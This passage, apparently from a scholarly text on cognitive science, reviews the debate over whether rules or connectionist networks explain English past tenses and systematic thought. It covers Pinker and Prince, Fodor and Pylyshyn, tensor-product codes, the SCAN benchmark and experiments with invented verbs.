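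Pinker and Prince had a similar explanation for double errors such as "wented", which Rumelhart and McClelland had counted among the network's successes. The network produces these forms by blending a vowel change with a regular ending. If children did the same, they should produce many other blends, but the recordings contained almost none. Children did say "wenting" and "thoughting", which suggests that they had mistaken "went" and "thought" for present-tense stems. In an experiment by Kuczaj, children heard the correct stem in a sentence about the future and had to put it in the past tense, and the double errors almost disappeared. The network always received the correct stem, so its double errors must have had a different cause from the children's.

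### A rule learner that makes the same mistakes

Pinker and Prince also argued that some of the network's real successes did not depend on its being a network. They sketched a simple learner that collects possible rules from examples. "Tip/tipped" yields a rule that adds a "t" sound after "p", and "walk/walked" yields one that adds it after "k". The learner then merges these into a single rule based on the features "p" and "k" share, with a strength of 2, one for each example. It also collects rules for irregular verbs, such as the vowel change in "sing/sang". To inflect a verb, the learner compares it with all these candidate rules at once, and the winner depends on each rule's strength and how closely the verb fits it.

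Such a learner could say "speaked" after saying "spoke", because the regular pattern would gain strength as the learner heard more regular verbs. Later processes would have to separate the general rule from accidental patterns. Pinker and Prince called the sketch "ridiculously simple" and did not offer it as a serious theory.

Pinker and Prince tested part of the idea on the ranking of vowel-changing verbs, where the network had roughly matched preschool children. The correlation between the network's ranking and the children's was 0.77 in its first five passes through the larger vocabulary, but fell to 0.31 over the next five and 0.14 over the following ten. Counting how many irregular verbs shared each vowel change gave a correlation of 0.71. These figures rest on only six groups of verbs, so the difference between 0.77 and 0.71 means little. But they support the claim that sensitivity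 to frequency explains much of the match, and a rule learner can also be sensitive to frequency.

### Three things connectionism might mean

These objections leave open what a more successful network would show. Pinker and Prince distinguished three possibilities.

On the *implementational* reading, networks carry out the elementary steps of a rule system, such as matching an input against memory. The rules still determine how those steps fit together and still explain what the system does. On the *eliminative* reading, networks replace rules as the explanation. No part of the network corresponds to a part of the rule system, and a rule at best roughly summarises the network's behaviour. On the *revisionist* reading, which falls between the other two, the network manipulates something like symbols, but ones that nobody studying the task on its own would have proposed.

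Rumelhart and McClelland presented their results as support for the eliminative reading. Pinker and Prince thought the network was mostly revisionist, since we can describe it as applying odd rules that replace some three-sound features with others. Those rules could then be compared with ordinary linguistic rules, and Pinker and Prince judged the odd ones worse.

They also rejected the idea that a rule must either be read by the system or merely describe its behaviour. They argued that if a mechanism is built so that everything the rule implies about it is true, then the theory that states the rule is exactly true of the mechanism, even if the rule isn't written down inside it. Their simplest example is a network whose only connections run from each input feature to the same output feature. It copies its input without reading an instruction to copy. This is close to the idea of a realised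 rule, although Davies's requirement of a common cause is stricter, because separate connections could copy each feature without any one mechanism doing all the copying.

### Why is the network wired that way?

In *Pinker & Prince Reply (long version)*, Pinker and Prince (1988) gave a test for whether a network merely implements a rule. The letter answered questions from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who posted it on 1 September 1988 to Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. Pinker and Prince denied ever claiming that networks cannot, in principle, learn the past tense. They were asking which theory is true of people, and they argued that a network deliberately wired to behave like a rule would not count against rules.

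The test is to ask why the network is wired the way it is. If a designer chose the features, layout and connections by consulting a theory of the regular rule, the answer will come from that theory, for instance that the regular rule ignores the sounds of the stem. Nothing about units and connections in general would have led to that design. Pinker and Prince held that such a network implements the rule, and that the rule provides the explanation.

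Their longer paper applies the same reasoning to Rumelhart and McClelland's design. A designer could preset the network to copy every stem, so that it would have to learn only how past forms differ from their stems. But nothing in the architecture distinguishes the connections that copy from any others, so only someone who already knew that regular verbs keep their stems would have a reason to preset them.

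### Lachter and Bever's charge

Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever made a related criticism in 1988, arguing that Rumelhart and McClelland had built linguistic knowledge into the original network's input code, so that the network only appeared to learn it. They called these built-in assumptions TRICS, for "the representations it crucially supposes".

One example is that the encoder blurs the triples by varying the first or last sound but never the middle one, whereas random noise would have blurred the middle sound too. Pinker and Prince report Lachter and Bever's observation that this partly restores the single sound as a unit of the code. This way of blurring makes sense if we already know that individual sounds matter and that they mostly interact with their immediate neighbours.

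Another example is that the code has more units for sounds at the edges of words than for the same sounds inside them. To save space, Rumelhart and McClelland had left out features whose two outer properties were of different kinds, but this did not exclude features containing the word-edge marker, because the marker has no phonetic properties. The extra units happen to help with the past tense, because the regular English ending follows the last sound of the stem and its pronunciation depends on that sound.

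The charge seems right, but we shouldn't conclude too much from it. Pinker and Prince themselves pointed out that no learner can find a pattern if its code leaves out the relevant information. A code that emphasises word endings still does not contain the instruction to add "-ed", and the network had to learn that from examples. Lachter and Bever's observations do undermine the claim that the simple learning procedure accounts for the network's success by itself, since phonological theory also contributed.

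### When training sets the weights

The letter's test works best for a network wired by hand. In Rumelhart and McClelland's network, a learning procedure set the weights by adjusting them to fit a set of verbs. Most of those verbs follow the regular rule, so the rule arguably helps to explain the weights, but it would do so equally for a network that had simply memorised every pair of stem and past tense.

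Pinker and Prince had partly anticipated the problem. They wrote that a network with no rules would have to get all its organisation from its examples and its simple learning procedure, and they doubted that these would be enough. If they were enough, the network would apparently count as eliminative under Pinker and Prince's test. Yet training might produce one mechanism that adds the past-tense ending to every regular verb, much as it produced the four weights that carry out the swap in the rule of 78.

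The test can also be wrong in the other direction. A designer could use the regular rule to work out a thousand past tenses and then wire a separate unit for each verb. The rule theory would explain every connection, but the network would contain only a list of stored past tenses.

So the test is a good way to decide how much credit a designer's theory deserves, and we can still apply it to the code, the layout and the choice of training examples. But we cannot use it to determine whether a trained network has a realised rule. Pinker and Prince's account of the eliminative reading contains a more useful idea for that purpose. They said that if the rule theory were only a rough summary, we could not match its components to parts of the network, stages in its growth or abilities lost through damage. We can look for such matches whether a designer or a training procedure set the weights.

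Pinker and Prince allowed that a network might succeed without simply implementing rules. It might depart from the rules in the same ways that people do, or its internal workings might correspond to nothing in the rule theory. In either case, they said, we would have to revise our understanding of language. This answers a complaint they might seem to invite, that they would count any failed network against connectionism and any successful one as an implementation of rules.

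### A third layer

Rumelhart and McClelland's network had only two layers of units, input and output. By 1988 researchers could use back-propagation to train networks with a layer of hidden units in between. This method measures the error at the output and works backwards through the connections to adjust the weights, including those that lead into the hidden units. Networks with hidden units can learn relationships that no two-layer network can.

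Egedi and Sproat tried a three-layer network on the past tense in 1988, at AT&T Bell Laboratories. It used a different decoder from the original and represented sounds by their position in the word instead of by triples. According to Pinker and Prince, its successes and failures were almost identical to those of the original. They had predicted this for any network that associates the sounds of present and past tenses through distributed representations. If their summary is accurate, it suggests that neither the triples nor the lack of a hidden layer was the main cause of the original's failures. But Pinker and Prince gave no figures, and they were not neutral, since the result supported their prediction.

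MacWhinney and Leinbach made a more ambitious attempt in 1991. They also used back-propagation, but replaced the triples with a template, a fixed series of slots for the consonants and vowels of a word. This solved the problem of words whose triples coincide, although they had to leave out verbs that did not fit the template. In one version they also supplied features of meaning so the network could distinguish verbs that sound alike. This resolves the narrow objection about "ring" and "wring", but not Pinker and Prince's point that meaning is the wrong guide to a verb's past tense.

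Bullinaria (1994) also notes in *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs* that MacWhinney and Leinbach tried to present verbs as often as people meet them, but their network still had not learned all the rare irregular verbs after 24,000 passes through the training set.

Plunkett and Marchman focused on the training schedule. In 1991 they trained a network with hidden units on an artificial vocabulary modelled on English verbs, without any sudden change in the vocabulary. The network could still get a verb right, then wrong, then right again, because different patterns competed for the same weights. In 1993 they started with a small vocabulary and enlarged it gradually. The network first memorised its verbs, then began to treat them systematically once the vocabulary had reached a certain size.

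Their work answers the objection that a network regularises irregular verbs only after a sudden influx of regular ones. It does not show that vocabulary growth causes the change in children, or answer the objections about homophones and variables.

### A symbolic competitor

Pinker and Prince had complained that nobody had an explicit rule-based model to compare with the network. In 1993, Ling and Marinov supplied a symbolic model that learned from the same kind of examples. Their Symbolic Pattern Associator builds decision trees, which are branching series of questions about the sounds in a verb, and uses the answers to choose the sounds of the past tense.

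Ling published a direct comparison with the template network in 1994, and Bullinaria answered with a new network the same year. Each system was trained on 500 verbs and tested on 500 others, all drawn from a set of 1,389 verbs, of which 1,253 were regular. The table gives the percentage correct, averaged over three runs.

| System | Unseen regular verbs | Unseen irregular verbs | All unseen verbs |
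|---|---|---|---|
| Template network | 60.3 | 15.0 | 55.6 |
| Symbolic Pattern Associator | 82.4 | 23.9 | 76.3 |
| Bullinaria's network | 89.5 | 16.2 | 82.9 |

The figures for regular verbs matter most, since nobody can be expected to know an irregular past tense they have never heard. The comparison isn't exact, because Bullinaria included verbs that did not fit the template and therefore used different random samples. With an improved template, the symbolic system reached 82.8 per cent overall, practically the same as his network's score.

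How each system represented words seems to have mattered more than whether it was a network. The results do not support a general advantage for either side. The symbolic system still got more than one in six unseen regular verbs wrong, so using symbols did not by itself give it the rule "add -ed to any stem".

Bullinaria's network moves along the verb one sound at a time, producing the output for each sound while taking account of up to six sounds on either side. Two markers at the end of each verb leave room for the past-tense ending. The network uses the same weights for a "b" wherever it occurs, whereas the template network has to learn about "b" separately for each slot. Since the average verb in the set had about five sounds, Bullinaria reasoned that the template network should need about five times as many examples. The results roughly agreed. When both networks learned only regular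 verbs, the template network got 82.6 per cent of unseen ones right after 500 examples, and his got 83.6 per cent after 100.

After training on 1,000 regular verbs, Bullinaria's network made no errors on the remaining regular ones. This is the strongest reply from the period to Pinker and Prince's count of failures. But when the 1,000 training verbs included irregular ones, the network got only 92.0 per cent of unseen regular verbs right, so learning the exceptions interfered with the general pattern. Bullinaria noted that people also sometimes give an unfamiliar verb an irregular past tense by analogy with a similar one.

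The network also partly learned to keep the stem intact. When Bullinaria presented each sound alone to one network trained on the mixed set, it returned every sound unchanged except "sh", which it deleted. In his code, "sh" is the second half of "ch", which disappears in "catch/caught" and "teach/taught". Copying had therefore become the default for almost every sound. But each sound had its own input unit, so the network had to learn to copy each one separately. It copied rare sounds much less reliably and could not sensibly handle a sound it had never encountered.

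English speakers can do better, as an example that Pinker and Prince borrowed from the linguist Morris Halle shows. Some people pronounce the composer's name "Bach" with its German final consonant, which no English word contains, yet they know that the past tense of a verb "to Bach" would end in "t". Bullinaria expected that a network could do the same if its code represented each sound by several features shared with other sounds, as Rumelhart and McClelland's had, but he had not yet tried it.

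## Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematic thought

In 1988 the journal *Cognition* printed *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, directly before Pinker and Prince's critique. Both papers were long attacks on connectionism. Pinker and Prince examined one network and one part of English grammar, while Fodor and Pylyshyn asked whether thoughts have parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument would stand even if a network formed every past tense correctly. They defended what they called the classical view, that thinking consists of operations on symbols, as computing does in an ordinary computer.

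### Thoughts that come in families

Any native English speaker who knows how to say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. Evans's phrase-book speaker might know how to say only one of these. Fodor and Pylyshyn used the same contrast to ask what mental representations are like, and they called the property that the phrase-book speaker lacks "systematicity".

Fodor and Pylyshyn held that thought is systematic too. If understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, then anyone who can understand both sentences about John and the girl can think both thoughts. They expected the same of animals without language. An animal that can learn to choose a picture in which a square is larger than a triangle should also be able to learn to choose one in which the triangle is larger. They admitted this was an empirical question, but said they were "prepared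 to bet" on the answer.

Their argument runs as follows.

1. Thought is systematic: a mind that can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. Symbols with parts, together with processes that respond to those parts, explain why. The two thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement, so a mind that can form one can form the other.
3. Nothing about a network of associated units requires it to be systematic. It may be able to represent one of the thoughts and not the other.
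4. So a network without such symbols and processes fails to explain systematicity, and a network that has them implements a symbol system.

The argument's last step is the implementation dilemma. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) says that connectionism either fails as a theory of the mind's architecture or offers no alternative to the classical one. Pinker and Prince tested for implementation by asking why a network has the wiring it has, but the dilemma depends only on whether the network's representations have parts and whether its processes respond to those parts.

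### What a labelled unit lacks

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine writes expressions on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, the machine writes P, so a single operation handles A&B, C&D and much longer expressions. In the network, a unit labelled "A&B" connects to a unit labelled "A". The first label contains the letter A, but the unit has no part that stands for A, and the network would run the same way with different labels. To infer C from C&D, it needs another connection, which it may or may not have. Such a network could draw the right conclusion from lists of two and four statements but not from a list of three, a kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought no mind has.

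Using several units for each thought doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose one unit stands for "John as subject", another for "loves" and another for "Mary as object". To represent that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, a network would turn on six such units. But it would turn on the same six to represent that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. A designer could add units for more specific roles, such as "John as the lover of Mary", but Fodor and Pylyshyn estimated that this would take about as many units as a language has sentences.

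Fodor and Pylyshyn also rejected the reply that networks might happen to be systematic. A designer could include a unit for "Mary loves John" in every network that has one for "John loves Mary", but a theory of the mind must explain why every mind is systematic.

### Rules that a symbol machine need not state

None of this requires the mind to contain stated rules. In a passage on the "explicitness of rules", Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that connectionists everywhere assumed it did. Some of a computer's operations must be wired in, because a computer that read all its rules from a program would need further rules for reading and applying those, and so on without end. A machine that never needs to inspect or change its program can have the whole program wired in.

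A classical machine does have to write out its data, the symbols it works on. Fodor and Pylyshyn give the example of a program that analyses sentences. It must produce an explicit description of each sentence's structure, showing for instance which words form the subject, but it need not contain a written grammar. In the terms used earlier, a classical machine can have a realised rule without a stated one.

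The passage implies that a network forming past tenses without an explicit rule would count against the view that Rumelhart and McClelland were attacking. It would not count against the classical view, whose supporters had argued for decades about which rules, if any, the mind represents explicitly. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that evidence of explicit rules would be more damaging to the connectionist side, because a connectionist network, as they defined it, cannot represent a rule explicitly or consult it. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, rejected much of the rest of Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper but agreed that the difference between implicit and explicit rules does not decide between the two sides.

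### Do symbols explain systematicity?

Critics have attacked every step of the argument. According to McLaughlin, some denied that thought is systematic and others said they did not understand the claim. He defends the claim, and it is hard to doubt for simple thoughts about who loves whom. It is less secure for reasoning. Chater and Oaksford wrote that no existing logical system captured more than an insignificant fraction of the inferences people make in experiments. Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that people fail at some inferences because those inferences are long or difficult, but that answer makes real gaps in systematicity harder to identify.

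The second step is weaker than it looks. Antony (1991), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, accepted that connectionists had to meet the challenge, but objected that the argument from the best explanation of systematicity to a classical mind is invalid. A classical program also need not be systematic. A programmer could write a grammar with separate lists of nouns for subjects and objects, and put "John" only on the subject list. This program would use symbols with parts and respond to those parts, yet it could handle "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John".

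Fodor and Pylyshyn had already argued that a classical theory would have to be specially designed to allow such gaps. They also cited evidence from Pinker that children never pass through a stage in which phrases have a different internal structure as subjects than as objects. But that is a fact about children's grammar that does not follow from the use of symbols. A single category of noun phrase that serves both positions prevents the gap. Symbols make such a category easy to write, but a programmer still has to choose it, much as a connectionist has to choose a code or a training procedure.

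### John and Mary in four numbers

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky responded to the challenge with a method called the tensor product. It represents a structure by binding each item, or filler, to its role. Aydede's *Language of Thought* describes how the method builds a whole sentence, but two roles and two fillers are enough to show how it works.

Let the code for John be (2, 1) and the code for Mary (1, 3). Let the code for the role of lover be (1, 1) and the code for the role of loved one (1, −1). If we simply add the codes for John and Mary, we get (3, 4) whoever loves whom. To bind a filler to a role, we instead multiply each number in the filler by each number in the role:

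- John as lover: (2×1, 2×1, 1×1, 1×1) = (2, 2, 1, 1)
- Mary as loved one: (1×1, 1×−1, 3×1, 3×−1) = (1, −1, 3, −3)

Adding these gives (3, 1, 4, −2), the code for "John loves Mary". The same procedure gives (1, 1, 3, 3) for Mary as lover and (2, −2, 1, −1) for John as loved one, which add up to (3, −1, 4, 2), the code for "Mary loves John". The two thoughts now have different codes, although they use the same fillers and roles. To include the verb, we would add a third role.

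We can also recover the parts. To find the lover in (3, 1, 4, −2), we split the code into the pairs (3, 1) and (4, −2), multiply each pair by the role code (1, 1) and add within each pair. This gives 4 and 2, which we halve to get (2, 1), the code for John. Using (1, −1) instead gives 2 and 6, which we halve to get (1, 3), the code for Mary. The recovery is exact because the two role codes are at right angles (1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0). If they weren't, this simple procedure would mix some of Mary's code into the answer for John.

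A network that uses this method can represent "Mary loves John" as soon as it can represent "John loves Mary", with no extra unit for the new thought. That meets the demand for a mechanism, at least for networks designed in this way. However, the codes get long. Combining a filler of 100 numbers with a role of 10 produces a code of 1,000, and in the simplest version, placing a whole sentence inside another multiplies the length again.

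In a 1990 reply, which Aydede quotes, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that a classical symbol must physically contain its parts, so that each part is present whenever the whole is. In the code (3, 1, 4, −2), no number belongs to John alone, because each mixes a contribution from John with one from Mary. They concluded that if the code's effects still depended on its parts, "that's a miracle".

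The worked example suggests otherwise. A layer of connections can multiply by the role code for the lover, which is an ordinary physical operation. The result is (2, 1) whenever John is the lover, whoever he loves. John's contribution has a definite effect even though it has no separate location, much as a singer's voice affects a recording in which no stretch of the groove belongs to that singer alone.

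### Turning sentences round without unpacking them

A network that recovers the parts of a code before using them might still seem to follow a classical procedure. In *Syntactic transformations on distributed representations* (1990), the philosopher David Chalmers therefore tested whether a network could use the structure of a code directly. He used a coding network designed by Jordan Pollack, which takes in the codes for several words, compresses them through a smaller middle layer and learns to reproduce them at the output. The pattern on the middle layer then serves as a code for the whole phrase, and the network can take that code as an input when it encodes a longer phrase.

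As Aydede reports the experiment, Chalmers used five names and five verbs, which make 125 active sentences such as "John loves Mary", along with their 125 passive forms. He trained a second network to turn the compressed codes of 70 active sentences into the codes of their passives without unpacking them. When he gave it the codes of the other 55, the coding network unpacked every output into the correct passive sentence. Changing passives to actives worked equally well.

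The result is good evidence that a process can respond to structure that has no separate physical parts, but it is narrower than a score of 100 per cent suggests. The coding network had already learned all 250 sentences, including those that were new to the second network. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* reports that when Chalmers trained the coding network on a random sample, he found that it generalised only to a limited extent. The later paper attributes this to his choice of codes for the individual words and reports perfect generalisation with a different choice. Success therefore depended heavily on the code, as it did in the past-tense networks. With five names in 70 training sentences, each name had almost certainly appeared both as subject and as object, so the test did not require the network to use a familiar name in a new position.

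### Must the parts sit side by side?

By the mid-1990s the two sides were at an impasse. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) observed that no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity in a non-classical way. One reason was that the two sides had not agreed on what "classical" meant.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had defined a classical system as one whose complex representations have parts that help to determine their meaning, and whose processes respond to that structure. Several connectionists agreed with Fodor and McLaughlin that a classical symbol must also physically contain its parts. These connectionists concluded that networks like Chalmers's were not classical.

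Aydede argued that the addition was a mistake, because joining symbols end to end is only one way to combine them. A numerical code is another. Let John be 1 and Mary be 2, and let the code for "x loves y" be 2 to the power x times 3 to the power y. Then "John loves Mary" is 2 × 9 = 18, and "Mary loves John" is 4 × 3 = 12. The numeral "18" doesn't contain the numeral for Mary, but we can still work out who loves whom, because every whole number above 1 has only one set of prime factors. Logicians have long used codes of this kind, named after Kurt Gödel, for entire formal languages.

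According to Aydede, a network that met both conditions would have a language of thought, however it stored the parts. He left open whether any existing network met them. His conclusion seems to favour Fodor and Pylyshyn, but it also makes their dilemma less threatening. In computer science, one system implements another when each operation of the higher-level program corresponds to particular operations in the lower-level system. A network could meet both conditions without carrying out any program that a classical theorist had written, and Aydede thought such a network would be an exciting discovery about how a language of thought can work.

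Chalmers found a different flaw, in the structure of the argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn reasoned from general features of networks to the conclusion that networks cannot explain systematicity. But they accepted that a network can implement a symbol machine, and that network would be systematic. If their argument applied to every network, it would be wrong about that one. If it applies only to some, we cannot tell which ones from general facts about units and connections.

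Chater and Oaksford accepted that networks implement symbol systems but denied that this made networks irrelevant to psychology. Suppose a program adds two numbers by repeatedly subtracting 1 from the second and adding 1 to the first until the second reaches zero. The program works, but it needs a million steps to add a million to a million, and most people do that sum in under a second. If neurons have time for only about a hundred steps in a second, this limit on the hardware rules the program out as a theory of how people add.

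Chater and Oaksford thought that hardware might also supply some of the reasoning. Their example was a man called Fred who passes the window at nine each morning on his way to buy a newspaper. The generalisation fails if it is Christmas Day, if someone is mugging him, or if he already has a paper, and nobody could write out all such exceptions in advance. Networks with overlapping codes offer a partial remedy. If such a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it automatically becomes more likely to infer that gorillas do too, unless it learns otherwise. Chater and Oaksford admitted that this is only a sketch of a solution, but it weakens the assumption that a network is of no further interest once it is called an implementation.

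### From an argument to a score

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued about what networks must or need not do but gave no procedure for measuring how systematic a particular network is. The obvious procedure is to withhold some combinations of familiar parts during training and test the network on them. The result depends on which combinations the experimenter withholds. Withholding every sentence in which a word plays a certain role is a much stronger test than withholding random sentences.

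Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their test, SCAN, has 20,910 commands in a small artificial language, and the network must translate each one into a series of actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes two jumps, and "walk left" becomes a left turn followed by a step. They used recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and carry information forward from each word to the next. The table gives the accuracy of the best network on each test.

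| What the network had not seen in training | Correct (per cent) |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the commands | 99.8 |
| Commands that need more actions than any in training | 20.8 |
| "Turn left" combined with other words | 90.3 |
| "Jump" combined with other words | 1.2 |

For the "jump" test, the training set included "jump" by itself and every command without that word, so the network had been trained on "walk twice", "run twice" and "jump". It still almost never produced the right actions for commands such as "jump twice", a failure that a randomly chosen test set would have hidden. The network did much better on "turn left" because left turns also occur in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so it had already been trained to combine them with other actions.

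Lake and Baroni reported a very different result in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They gave 25 people a few examples of invented words paired with coloured circles, and asked them to interpret new combinations. The people's answers fitted the intended rules 80.7 per cent of the time. Lake and Baroni then trained a transformer, the kind of network used in modern language models, on a long series of small artificial languages. The words changed meaning from one language to the next, so the network had to use the examples it received each time rather than memorised meanings. It scored 82.4 per cent on the task the people had done, and made some of the same kinds of error.

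With similar training, the network made almost no errors on the SCAN test with "jump". One answer to the demand for a mechanism that makes minds systematic is therefore that practice in recombining parts can do it, without a special architecture for symbols. But the network failed on every command that needed a longer series of actions than it had met in training. It had learned to put new words into familiar patterns, which is only part of what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by systematic thought.

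Large language models soon did much better on SCAN than the early networks had. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Denny Zhou and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 just 14 worked examples and reported at least 99 per cent accuracy on SCAN, including the longer commands. Their prompts showed the model how to break a command into shorter ones and solve those in order. When the prompts showed step-by-step reasoning without this breakdown, accuracy was 16 per cent. Some of the systematicity therefore came from the method in the prompt, and the model had also been trained on a vast amount of text and code before it saw any SCAN command.

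### What a systematicity test can show about one rule

A network can be systematic without having a particular rule, or have the rule without being systematic. It might use a single mechanism to add "-ed" to every regular verb and yet fail to distinguish "John chased Mary" from "Mary chased John". Another network might use tensor products to keep those two thoughts distinct while storing each past tense as a separate item. A network's score for recombining words in general therefore doesn't show whether it has the past-tense rule.

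SCAN provides a more specific test. Its word "twice" has its own rule, which is to perform the action two times. The recurrent networks' failure on "jump" shows that they had not learned this rule in a form that covers every verb. One mechanism could still have handled "twice" for all the verbs they had met in combination, so the failure does not show that they stored each command separately. "Jump" was also the only verb that always appeared alone in training, so the training data gave some support for treating it as an exception.

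Success on "jump twice" would rule out a stored answer, as "ricked" did in Berko's experiment, but leave two explanations open. The network might have one mechanism that repeats the action named by any verb. Or it might have a separate pathway for each familiar verb, with "jump" using the pathway for "walk" because training gave the two words similar codes. Testing verbs with very different codes would help to separate these explanations. Ablation would also help, because disabling a single repeating mechanism should disrupt "twice" for every verb, while disabling the pathway for "walk" should affect "walk" and "jump" but not "run twice".

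## What invented verbs, German plurals, children's errors and brain damage showed

In the 1990s much of the dispute moved from what a network could learn to what speakers do. Pinker and his colleagues still held that rules produce the regular forms, but they had given up the idea that speakers memorise the irregular ones as a plain list. Pinker's *Words and Rules* divided language between an associative memory for words and a set of rules that combine symbols. The memory holds irregular past tenses and works like a pattern associator, so a speaker who knows "fling/flung" and "cling/clung" may extend the pattern to a new verb. If memory supplies no past tense, a default rule adds "-ed", however unlike familiar verbs the new one is.

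Connectionists held that a single network produces both regular and irregular past tenses. Both theories now explained irregular patterns by resemblance to remembered verbs, so the evidence that could distinguish between them had to come mainly from regular forms.

### Spling and ploamph

In 1983 the linguists Joan Bybee and Carol Moder asked people for the past tenses of invented verbs that resembled "string" and "fling" to different degrees. For "spling", 44 per cent answered "splung". For "shink", which is less similar, 24 per cent answered "shunk", and for "sid" only 7 per cent answered "sud". Irregular patterns evidently spread by resemblance. Bybee and Moder suspected that the regular pattern might spread in the same way, but nobody had the data to test this.

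For *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*, Prasada and Pinker (1993) made up 60 verbs. Thirty varied in how closely they resembled families of irregular verbs, as in the earlier experiment. The other thirty varied in how closely they resembled regular verbs. Ten of these rhymed with many regular verbs, as "plip" does with "clip" and "drip". Another ten, including "smaig", combined sounds in ways that no English verb does. The last ten, including "ploamph", also ended in groups of consonants that end no English verb. In one experiment, 24 people read a definition of each verb and wrote a form of it in a sentence that called for the past tense. Prasada and Pinker then trained a copy of Rumelhart and McClelland's network on 422 common verbs and tested it on the same invented verbs.

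| Invented verbs | Regular forms from people, out of 10 | From the network, out of 10 | From the network trained only on regular verbs, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like "plip" | 9.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Like "smaig" | 9.2 | 4 | 6 |
| Like "ploamph" | 8.9 | 1 | 2 |

The people's small decline was not statistically significant. With the irregular-sounding verbs, they produced fewer irregular answers as the resemblance weakened, from 5.9 out of 10 to 4.6 and then 3.7. The network's regular answers declined much as an irregular pattern would, and it produced "bro" as the past tense of "ploanth" and "imin" as the past tense of "smeeb".

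Two checks showed that unusual sounds alone did not explain the network's errors. When Prasada and Pinker trained it directly on the 60 regular past tenses, it produced 59 of them. When they trained it to copy verbs unchanged, it copied 28 of the 30 regular-like verbs, including all ten of the strangest. It had trouble when it had to copy a strange verb and add an ending at the same time. Prasada and Pinker attributed some of this to the old input code, which marks the last sounds of a word more reliably than sounds inside it. Adding an ending moves the last sounds of the stem to the inside. The network also had to choose among three pronunciations of the ending.

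The experiment is strong evidence against the 1986 network as a model of adult speakers. It is weaker evidence against networks in general, because adults know thousands of regular verbs, ten times as many as this network was trained on. Prasada and Pinker doubted that more training would make the network perform like adults, because the network could not learn about sounds like those in "ploamph" from any English verb.

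### Does resemblance help regular verbs too?

In two further experiments, with 20 and 22 people, Prasada and Pinker asked for ratings from 1 to 7. This time people rated the regular past tenses of strange verbs lower than those of ordinary ones. But they also disliked the stems of the strange verbs, so a low rating for "ploamphed" could reflect dislike of "ploamph" itself. Once Prasada and Pinker adjusted for the rating of each stem, resemblance to regular verbs had no detectable effect on the ratings of regular past tenses, though resemblance to irregular verbs still affected those of irregular ones.

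McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, objected that this "may be correcting away a real effect". If strange sounds make a verb both unpleasant and hard to inflect, subtracting the unpleasantness can also remove some of the difficulty. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to the written answers, which needed no correction. Those answers rule out an effect close to the size of the network's, though a small one could have gone undetected among 24 people.

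Prasada and Pinker had allowed for a small effect of similarity. In the strict version of their theory, speakers never store regular past tenses, so familiar ones cannot help with new ones. In the weaker version, speakers may store some, and these may help slightly with similar verbs, but the regular ending should never fail for lack of a similar verb.

A more basic problem is that indifference to how familiar a verb sounds doesn't show that a speaker has a default rule. Eddington (2000), in *Analogy and the dual-route model of morphology*, reproduced these results with two models that work by analogy and contain no rule for "-ed". A model that looks for the closest remembered verbs will always find some, however distant they are, and for a verb like "ploamph" most of them will be regular. It need not do worse as verbs become stranger, because it compares distances and doesn't require a minimum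 similarity. Rumelhart and McClelland's network had to build each feature of the answer from connections it had already strengthened, so it did worse on verbs unlike those it was trained on.

### Many weighted rules

McClelland and Patterson describe work in which the linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes avoided the problem of strange sounds by using invented verbs that all sounded acceptable as English. They varied how dependable the past tense was among real verbs with similar endings. More than 300 verbs in their collection end in a voiceless fricative, a hissing sound such as the last one in "rush" or "laugh", and all of them are regular. They called a group of similar verbs with such a dependable past tense an "island of reliability". People gave higher ratings to the regular past tenses of invented verbs that fell within these islands, even after the researchers allowed for competition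 from irregular patterns. Albright and Hayes (2003) concluded in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses* that a theory that derives every regular form from a single rule can't explain this effect.

Albright and Hayes proposed that speakers have many rules rather than none. *Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization* describes their program for learning these rules. Like the simple learner that Pinker and Prince sketched, it starts with one rule per verb and merges rules that make the same change. For example, it merges the rules for "miss/missed" and "press/pressed" into one that adds "t" after any "s" that follows a vowel of the kind found in both verbs, whatever comes before the vowel. Further merging produces broader rules, up to one that adds the regular ending to any verb, but the program also keeps the narrow rules.

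To score a rule, the program counts the verbs the rule could apply to, *n*, and the verbs it gets right, *x*. A perfect record on five verbs deserves less trust than a nearly perfect record on a thousand, so the program lowers the score when *n* is small:

confidence = p − z√(p(1 − p)/n), where p = (x + 0.5)/(n + 1).

The number *z* sets how severe the reduction is. With *z* equal to 1, a rule that is right for 5 verbs out of 5 scores 0.79, and one that is right for 300 out of 300 scores 0.996. If the broadest rule is right for 860 of the 1,000 most common verbs, roughly the share that are regular, it scores 0.85. A new verb's regular form gets the score of the best rule that covers the verb, which is 0.996 for a verb ending in a hissing sound and 0.85 for one that fits no narrower rule. The program makes both verbs regular but gives the first form a higher score, and people also prefer that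 form.

Graded judgements therefore do not prove that rules are absent. Each of the program's rules is explicit and either covers a verb or doesn't, but the program's output is graded because some rules have given the right form more often than others for the verbs they cover. A single rule could also produce graded behaviour if it competed with a memory that sometimes supplies an irregular form and sometimes nearly does.

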